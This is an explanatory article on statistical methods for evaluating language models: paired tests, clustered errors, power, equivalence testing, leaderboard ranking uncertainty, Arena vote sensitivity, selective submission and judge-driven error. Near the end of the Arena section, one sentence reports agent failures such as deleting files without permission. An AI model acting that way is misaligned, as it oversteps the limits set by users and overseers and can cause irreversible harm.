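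On most benchmarks, the total paired variance with one run per item is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of the models. In the 500-item example, using A's accuracy gives a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with the true 2.0. A reader can therefore roughly check whether a difference is larger than chance from the two published scores and the number of items.

Wang derives the rule by assuming that both models have the same chance *u* of solving an item, and that *u* follows a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, in which most items are either very easy or very hard. Paired data noise is then zero, and the prediction noise is the average of 2*u*(1 − *u*), which equals *p*(1 − *p*). The rule holds fairly well even where the assumptions fail. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer code, data noise dominates at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the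 total is about the same at both temperatures.

At the more usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1, paired prediction noise is typically larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half that from prediction noise. Repeated runs are therefore very effective when combined with pairing, as Wang's figures for HumanEval show. These figures are for typical models with near 50% accuracy on its 164 programming problems.

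| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either technique alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4, because each reduces a kind of noise that the other doesn't.

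The findings come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang did not correct for related questions. The rule for total noise fails on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing. Average scores can also measure something other than what matters to a user. If one model has a 60% chance of getting each question right and another has a 90% chance, the gap is large. But if users can run each model many times and take the most common answer, both will almost always be right.

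### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether the error bar should include data noise depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as NIST AI 800-3, formalizes the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected success rate on the fixed items of one test, so only prediction noise affects an estimate of it. Generalized accuracy is the model's expected success rate on the wider population of items from which the test is treated as a sample, so an estimate of it also contains data noise.

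Two models can therefore differ on one measure and not on the other. Suppose that A and B answer the 500 items five times each and A's average lead comes out at 2 points, with the same variances as before:

| Target | Variance per item | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.150/5 = 0.030 | 0.77 points | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Generalized accuracy | 0.048 + 0.030 = 0.078 | 1.25 points | −0.5 to 4.5 |

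Model A did better on these 500 items, but the difference could be due to chance, so we can't conclude that it would also do better on 500 new ones.

Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the benchmark contains every item the model will handle, such as a fixed list of 500 forms that a company wants to process. A buyer of the leave assistant needs generalized accuracy, because the assistant will have to answer next month's questions. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Such intervals are correct for benchmark accuracy, but readers will usually take them as evidence about a model's general ability.

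Intervals that are too wide are also common. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √*n*, is valid for generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that the formula overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy because it includes noise from sampling the items, which are fixed in that case.

### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each model. In its simplest textbook form, model *j* succeeds on item *i* with a probability $p_{ij}$ that satisfies

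$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = a_j + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $a_j$ is the ability of the model and $b_i$ is the easiness of the item. Averaging $p_{ij}$ over the whole bell curve of easiness gives the model's generalized accuracy.

The group tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages, and its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower.

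This precision depends on extra assumptions. Plain averages require only that the items are a fair sample. The simple model above also requires that easiness follows a bell curve and that ability and easiness add up on this particular scale. It doesn't account for A being stronger in chemistry and B in physics, and if so, it can make their gap look more certain than it is. An analyst can add terms for such patterns and check the fit, but must think to do so. A mixed model also cannot correct for a bad sample, such as a mailbox full of last year's leave questions.

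The estimates of difficulty showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task, but the questions in that task varied more in difficulty. Extra runs would therefore help more on the fallacy task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

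### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one text or by translating the same question into ten languages. If a model misreads the text, it may get all the questions about it wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For the paired difference, with $d_{ic}$ the difference on item *i* of group *c* and $\bar d$ the average difference, the formula is

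$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_{ic} - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

We add up the deviations within each group before squaring. If the deviations in a group tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Suppose the 500 items are 100 questions in five wordings each. The variance is then larger by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items in a group, here the five wordings of a question, and *ρ* is the correlation between differences within a group. With *ρ* = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 3.0 points, and *z* falls from 2.0 to about 1.4. With *ρ* = 1, the 500 items provide no more information than 100 would, and *z* is 0.9.

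Miller measured how much clustering changes the standard error in results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the simple formula. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Clustered standard errors are needed when the test's builders drew items in groups and the claim is about new groups. They aren't needed when the claim is only about accuracy on the benchmark itself, because runs on different items are independent even if the items resemble each other. Repeated runs of one item also form a group. In the example, treating five runs on each of 500 items as 2,500 independent results gives a standard error of 0.9 points, when the correct figure is 1.25.

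Clustered formulas become unreliable when there are only a few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses sets of 100 math problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates problems by changing the names and numbers in templates. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 points between sets when every problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time, and a bootstrap that resampled whole templates raised this only to 85%.

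Qiu estimated *ρ* from other data, such as a pilot test, and widened the interval accordingly, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets. When *ρ* is high, more variants are a poor substitute for more templates. With a *ρ* of 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the noise by only about 2%. Tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified had far less in common, with a typical *ρ* of about 0.04, so using few projects did much less harm.

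### Small samples

The normal approximation behind *z* also fails when there are few items. If a model gets all of 20 questions right, the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Wilson's interval, which uses a slightly longer formula, is 84% to 100%, and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval is 83% to 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested methods for computing 95% intervals on simulated results where they knew the true accuracy. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. With 100 independent items, its intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian method came close to 95% at every sample size.

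The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution for the accuracy before anyone sees the results, and updates it with them. With a flat prior, *s* successes in *n* items give a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. Unlike a confidence interval, the method can also give the probability that one model is better. For the 500-item example, a flat prior on A's share of the disagreements gives a probability of about 98% that A is better.

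In the simulations of paired comparisons and grouped questions, only Bayesian methods had the right coverage in small samples. The setup favored them, because the true accuracies came from the same flat distribution that the methods assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the tests with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than those based on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that this approximation is fine for tests with thousands of items.

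In a paired comparison, the number of items on which the models disagree matters more than the total number of items. Suppose A alone is right on five items and B alone on none. Five coin tosses all land on the same side 6.25% of the time, so the exact test does not find a significant difference at the 5% level. McNemar's formula gives *z* = 2.2 and a chance of 2.5%, which makes the difference look significant. Both results are the same whether the benchmark has 50 items or 5,000.

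### Statistical power

Power is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. In the 500-item example with one run, the observed gap must exceed 3.9 points to be significant. If A is truly 4 points better, that happens only 52% of the time. If A is truly 2 points better, a significant result in its favor will show a lead of more than 3.9 points, about twice the true lead or more.

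Rearranging the standard error gives Miller's formula for the number of items needed to detect a true gap *δ* with 80% power at the 5% level. With *K* runs of both models per item, it is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\text{data noise} + \text{prediction noise}/K}{\delta^2}$$

A gap of 4 points between A and B requires about 970 items with one run each, or 385 items with five runs each. The second plan takes about twice as many runs but needs far fewer checked answers, which is worthwhile if experts have to write them. A gap of 2 points requires four times as many items under either plan.

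Some benchmarks cannot separate the models at the top of their rankings. *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests request-routing software in twelve languages, has 322 items in its main comparison. The top five systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, so at a 1% significance level the test can reliably detect only gaps of at least 3.6 points between them. The largest gap among these five is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, and two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points to be told apart. *PolyRoute* therefore publishes no rankings by language.

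### Equivalence and non-inferiority

A finding of "no significant difference" does not mean two models are equally good, because the test may have too little power to detect a real difference. The unpaired analysis of A and B found no significant difference, but its interval included a lead of 9 points for A. With only 20 items, a test would find no significant difference between almost any two models.

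Someone who wants to show that two models are equally good needs a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. An equivalence test succeeds if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. A non-inferiority test looks at only one side and succeeds if the model is at most slightly worse. It suits a buyer who wants to switch to a cheaper model without losing much accuracy. With a margin of 3 points, different intervals lead to different conclusions:

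| 95% interval for A's lead, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 3.5 to 8 | A is better by more than the margin |
| 0.1 to 7.9 | A is better, but perhaps too little to matter |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | A is better, and the two are equivalent in practice |
| −1 to 2 | The two are equivalent |
| −1.1 to 9.1 | A is non-inferior to B, and may be much better |
| −4 to 5 | The data settle nothing |

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin, as in the line "0.5 to 2.5". *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared twelve models' scores in the two languages, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. The difference was significant for four models under McNemar's test, but the largest of the four was 4.8 points, and all twelve models passed the equivalence test.

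Whoever runs the test must fix the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to pass. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, advises basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, rather than picking a round number. Brom and Weigang, whose work on confidence cut-offs appeared in the previous section, set a margin of 2 points in advance and used it for every later comparison of accuracy. If B costs much less than A and the company has decided it can give up 5 points, the interval of 0.1 to 7.9 does not justify switching to B, because it extends past 5.

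The standard equivalence test, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), uses a 90% interval because it tests each side at the 5% level. The engineers' guide uses a stricter 95% interval. When items are grouped, the interval has to be based on a clustered standard error. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) works out a non-inferiority test of this kind for measures that combine counts of true and false alarms.

Showing equivalence usually takes more items than people expect. With 500 items and 20% disagreement, the 90% interval extends 3.3 points to either side, so even an observed gap of exactly zero would not establish equivalence within 3 points. For 80% power when the true gap is zero, the required number of items is

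$$n = (1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times \frac{\text{share of items with disagreement}}{\text{margin}^2}$$

which comes to about 1,900 here. The difficulty of the items does not appear in the formula.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, was as good as the original. No claim stated a margin in advance or came with item-by-item results for the tasks it covered. Singh says that readers therefore cannot check the claims, but does not say that they are false.

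In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 math problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that showing the two are equivalent within 2 points would take 2,730 items. That is too few, because equivalence requires passing two tests, and the formula allows for failing only one of them by using 0.84 instead of 1.28. With 2,730 items, the power would be about 60%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,800 items.

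Having the same accuracy also doesn't make two models interchangeable. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145, the two models got different items right.

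## How can many models be ranked without false winners?

A test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between two equally accurate models one time in twenty. That error rate is tolerable for a single comparison, but leaderboards, the published tables that rank models by score, compare dozens of models. *K* models make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four models make 6 pairs and twenty make 190. If all twenty were equally accurate, we would expect 9 or 10 of the 190 tests to find a difference.

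Six independent tests at the 5% level would find at least one false difference 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests, but they aren't independent because each model appears in three of them, which lowers the figure somewhat. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally accurate models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests found at least one difference in 19% of 2,000 simulations.

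### Correcting for the number of pairs

Statisticians often begin with an omnibus test, which checks in one step whether all the models could have the same accuracy. One version, repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), divides the variation in scores into a part due to the models, a part due to the questions and a remainder. It then computes

$$F = \frac{\text{variation between models}/(K-1)}{\text{remaining variation}/\big((n-1)(K-1)\big)}$$

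for *K* models and *n* questions. *F* is close to 1 if the models are equally accurate. In the simulation, this test raised a false alarm 5.2% of the time, about as often as it should.

A large *F* shows only that at least two models differ. If one of ten models is much worse than the rest, the *F*-test will nearly always be significant, but this doesn't prevent false positives in the 36 pairs among the other nine. The pairwise tests therefore need their own correction for multiple comparisons.

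Each pairwise test gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally accurate. Bonferroni's correction divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. In the simulation, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to 4.2%. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences.

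Mandujano Reyes also applied both corrections to six older open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The omnibus test was clearly significant (p = 0.0005). Five of the 15 pairs differed before correction, and three of those differences survived:

| Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Gap in points | p-value | Holm's cutoff | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
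| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | below 0.001 | 0.05/15 = 0.0033 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.05/14 = 0.0036 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.05/13 = 0.0038 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.05/12 = 0.0042 | no |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | not reached | no |

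Bonferroni's correction, which uses a cutoff of 0.0033 for every test, keeps the same three. A mixed model fitted to the same data gives the third a p-value of 0.0034, which just misses Bonferroni's cutoff but would pass Holm's. Analysts should therefore choose the procedure before they see the results.

Corrections also make real differences harder to detect. With 15 pairs, *z* has to exceed about 2.9 instead of 1.96, and a test needs roughly 80% more items to keep the same power. Making fewer comparisons reduces this loss of power. A company that only wants to compare five candidates with its present model runs five tests, so its Bonferroni cutoff is 0.01. If its present model were Mistral-7B-v0.1, the difference from Qwen1.5-7B-Chat would also be significant. But the company must choose the reference model in advance, because choosing it afterwards for ranking first is in effect comparing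 all 15 pairs.

### Confidence sets for ranks

The surviving differences can also show how much is known about each model's position. A confidence set for a rank is the range of positions that the data leave open. If *b* models are clearly better than a given model and *w* are clearly worse, its rank lies between 1 + *b* and *K* − *w*. For the six models, Bonferroni's correction gives these sets:

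| Model | Accuracy | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 1–4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 1–5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 1–6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 1–6 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 2–6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 3–6 |

Four of these models could be the best, and so could the one in fourth place by accuracy, although a table of accuracies alone would show a single winner.

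Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish simultaneous from marginal sets of ranks. Simultaneous sets, like those in the table, contain all the models' true ranks at once with 95% confidence. A marginal set contains one model's true rank with the same confidence, which is enough for someone asking whether that model is in the top three. It can be narrower because it needs fewer comparisons. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone, chosen in advance, the five tests above narrow the range to 1–3.

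Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, as many readers do, can miss significant differences. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 1 point, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 points, but a gap of 2.8 is significant. Pairing usually lowers that threshold further. Among the six models, two of the three differences that survived correction are between models whose intervals overlap. Intervals can also lead readers to trust a ranking too much. With twenty models, on average one 95% interval will miss the true score, so a ranking built from these intervals has no 95% guarantee as a whole.

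The noise depends on which two models are compared, as Wang points out, so making error bars wider or narrower can't solve this. Suppose a leaderboard has two versions of one model and two versions of another. The standard error of the gap between two scores is 0.5 points within each family and 2 points between families. Error bars of about 0.35 points per model would be right within families, but they would imply a standard error of 0.5 points between families too. Error bars of 1.4 points would be right between families but four times too large within them. No set of four error bars fits all the pairs, so a reliable leaderboard has to report uncertainty for pairs.

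### Rankings from human votes

The best-known leaderboard ranks models by people's preferences instead of by right and wrong answers. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, then Arena. Visitors type any request they like, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the answer they prefer. By June 2026, the site had collected more than 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength $\theta_i$:

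$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The second form uses the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 20 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)), a win rate of about 53%. To tell this apart from a coin toss, the 95% interval around the win rate *p* must exclude one half, which requires

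$$n > \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

direct votes between the two models, leaving out ties.

| Elo gap | Win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 185 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |

With 1,160 votes, the chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points is only about 50%, because the observed win rate will fall below the true one about half the time. An 80% chance requires nearly 2,400 votes.

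The Bradley–Terry model compares two language models using their results against shared opponents as well as their direct contests. This assumes that a single strength per model can describe every matchup. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the formula predicts that A beats C in 69%. If voters are evenly split between A and C, no set of strengths can fit all three results.

Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the lower end of its own. This is clearer than a bare rank, but it still relies on the overlap test. Bradley–Terry scores add another problem because votes determine only the differences between models, so someone has to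 fix the zero point, for example by giving one model a set score. That choice changes the width of each model's interval but doesn't affect the intervals for differences.

The method of Avelar Menendez and colleagues works with the differences directly and lets each model's strength depend on the prompt. They applied it to about 55,000 Arena votes, looking at five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The order changed with prompt length. For long prompts, the confidence sets were too wide to rank several of the models against each other. A company that summarizes long contracts therefore can't assume that the overall ranking applies to its work.

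Human votes are expensive for anyone who doesn't run a popular website. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) combines a small number of human votes with many comparisons by an LLM judge and still gives rank sets with a guaranteed level of coverage.

### How few votes can change the winner

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Their program estimates how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates all the scores. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes from historical Chatbot Arena data swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

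In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote's influence in the Bradley–Terry calculation depends on the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. A loss counts for 0.9 if the model had a 90% chance of winning, and for 0.5 if the contest was even.

The program looks for the worst case, so its result doesn't show that a random loss of two votes would have changed anything. The result mostly reflects a near tie at the top, which a rank set would probably have shown too. But Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where confidence intervals had picked out a single winner, yet removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead. With 100,000 direct votes, a 20-point gap is far larger than chance would explain, but removing under 6% of the votes,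 all of them wins for the leader, would erase it. Collecting more votes doesn't fix this, because the share would be the same with ten million.

Rankings outside AI can also be this sensitive. In a set of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 was enough to change the top team. MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, was much less sensitive, and changing its top model took the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the careful questions and expert judges. But MT-bench has only six models, so its leading models may simply be further apart.

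### Selective submission

Developers can also create a false winner by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 243 models and found that developers could test unreleased versions under code names and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

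The highest of several scores will, on average, overstate how good that version is, even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error *s*, the highest will exceed the true value by an average of about 0.6*s* with two versions, 1.5*s* with ten and 2*s* with 27. A score based on 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 11 Elo points, so the best of 27 equal versions would look about 22 points better than it is.

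To test this in practice, the group submitted the same Cohere model twice. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says the two scores for the identical model have overlapping intervals and the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, since the 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

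In its response, LMArena also rejects the simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which range from about 50 to 100 points, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good versions, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes only from luck.

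If the versions really differ, testing many of them also gives an advantage that isn't luck. It finds the version that best suits Arena's voters, and new votes won't remove that lead. LMArena considers this a service, because it believes a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting, meaning that a model improves on the test without improving elsewhere. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about the leaderboard.

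The published version of a model can also differ from the one that earned the votes. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

Arena has since changed several of its methods, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 it began giving less weight to contests that occur often, so that heavily sampled models no longer dominate the calculation. In September it began filtering out voters with abnormal patterns and marking the scores of models tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes stay in the calculation, waiting for new ones removes only part of the bias. For example, a model with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones would keep about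 three fifths of whatever luck had added to its old score.

Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, a ban on withdrawing scores. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Once testing of a public model begins, Arena won't stop it or withhold the score. A developer who wants a score at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will sell.

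### What the votes measure

A vote records which of two answers one visitor preferred, for a request that the visitor chose. Presentation affects that choice. In 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control" for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. In its general form, the method adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma\,(\text{style}_i - \text{style}_j)$$

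Here $\gamma$ is the advantage that voters give to the style, and $\theta$ is what remains. The adjustment is imperfect because style and content are related. If a model's answers are longer because they include necessary exceptions to a rule, controlling for length will remove some of the credit the model deserves. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in votes from converted chat sessions. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

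The ranking also depends on who votes. Suppose 70% of voters are programmers, who prefer model A in 60% of contests, and 30% are lawyers, who prefer model B in 65%. A wins 52.5% of all votes and leads by 17 Elo points, although a law firm should probably choose B. If half the voters were lawyers, B would lead. Arena's voters are self-selected, while Prolific's preference leaderboard, *HUMAINE*, recruits people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain. This recruitment makes it clearer whose preferences the ranking describes, but those people may still differ from a particular company's staff.

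Even a perfect sample of voters would provide only weak evidence of trustworthiness. Take the two leave assistants from the first section. Of 100 questions, A got 8 wrong, while B got 2 wrong and referred 12. Suppose voters can't recognize a wrong answer about leave, always prefer an answer to a referral and otherwise choose at random. A then wins the 12 contests where B made a referral and half of the other 88. This gives A 56% of the votes and a lead of 42 Elo points, even though it gives four times as many wrong answers as B. The scores also only compare models with each other, so the top model can still be too unreliable to use.

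Arena has started to measure some of what votes miss. In July, it added a factuality ranking, for which it labeled more than 2 million claims in models' answers as true or false. The ranking combines these labels with votes and gives factuality a weight of 25% by default. Arena says that an inaccurate model can't reach the top under this weighting, but a user who mainly fears wrong answers may want a higher weight. As of July, factuality was an optional setting that visitors had to switch on (Arena, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). In October, Arena (2026) introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models on failures such as deleting files without permission, based on 90,000 agent sessions.

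## How much of the result comes from the judge, the prompt and the test setup?

Suppose the company with the leave assistants has an LLM judge grade their answers. (The numbers are again invented.) Some judges are stricter than others, so the pass rate for the same answers varies across the judges the company might reasonably have picked, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 400 questions, the choice of questions adds a standard error of 2 points, so the total standard error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

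With 40,000 questions, the error from the choice of questions falls to 0.2 points, but the total error is still 2.0 points because the judge is as strict as before. Adding questions also makes a confidence interval less trustworthy if it allows only for the choice of questions. Such an interval contains the average pass rate over all suitable judges 83% of the time with 400 questions but 15% of the time with 40,000, because it narrows around the pass rate from one judge. The same thing happens when only one prompt is used.

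### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined error from all these choices "total evaluation error". The approach comes from generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to separate, for example, the ability of pupils from the strictness of examiners. Leaving out temperature and a remainder term, the variance of an average score is

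$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt×judge}}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVMR}$$

for *N* items, *V* wordings of the prompt, *M* judges and *R* runs. The terms with a × are interactions. The item×judge term, for instance, measures how far judges disagree about particular items after allowing for their general strictness. Only the terms with *N* underneath shrink when the evaluator adds items. An evaluator can estimate the components in a small pilot study, then try out different values of *N*, *V*, *M* and *R* to see which purchase reduces the error most.

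Messing applied this to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers in 12 categories such as hate speech and self-harm. The non-profit MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work. Four models answered 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts, and three LLM judges rated the resulting 141 items using five wordings of their instructions. For contrast, Messing also analyzed MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge because it has an answer key.

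| Share of the variance of the average score | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 43.8% | – |
| Item×judge | 16.7% | – |
| Prompt×judge | 12.4% | – |
| Items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Differences between categories | under 5% | 7.7% |
| Item×tested model | – | 10.5% |
| Tested models | – | 6.7% |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% | 2.7% |

On AILuminate, the three terms that involve judges make up 73% of the variance. Leaving out any one judge gives a share between 68% and 83%. The judges agreed on most answers, 94% of which were safe, and differed on the borderline ones. Prompt wording has little effect by itself, but the prompt×judge term is fairly large, so a rewording that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient.

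In the safety study and a study of political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

The simplest AILuminate design uses one judge, one prompt and one run. A design with three judges and three prompts cut its standard error by 49% but needed nine times as many evaluations. Using all five prompts, with eight runs each, took 120 times as many evaluations as the simplest design and reduced the error by only another 5%. A calculation from the published shares suggests that adding items alone, no matter how many, would have cut the error by less than about a fifth.

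On MMLU, it makes more sense to add questions. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, and a plan that asked each question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's recommended plan. The recommended plan used all 200 available questions before adding prompt wordings, which eventually reduced its error to about half that of a plan with a single wording. The full MMLU has thousands more questions, so an evaluator who wasn't limited to 200 could have kept adding them.

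A model's apparent sensitivity to its prompt depends heavily on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth wording that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Earlier work that Messing cites found that formatting alone could change accuracy by up to 76 points. Such a change could also occur because the grading program failed to read the answers, which is worth checking before concluding that formatting confused the model.

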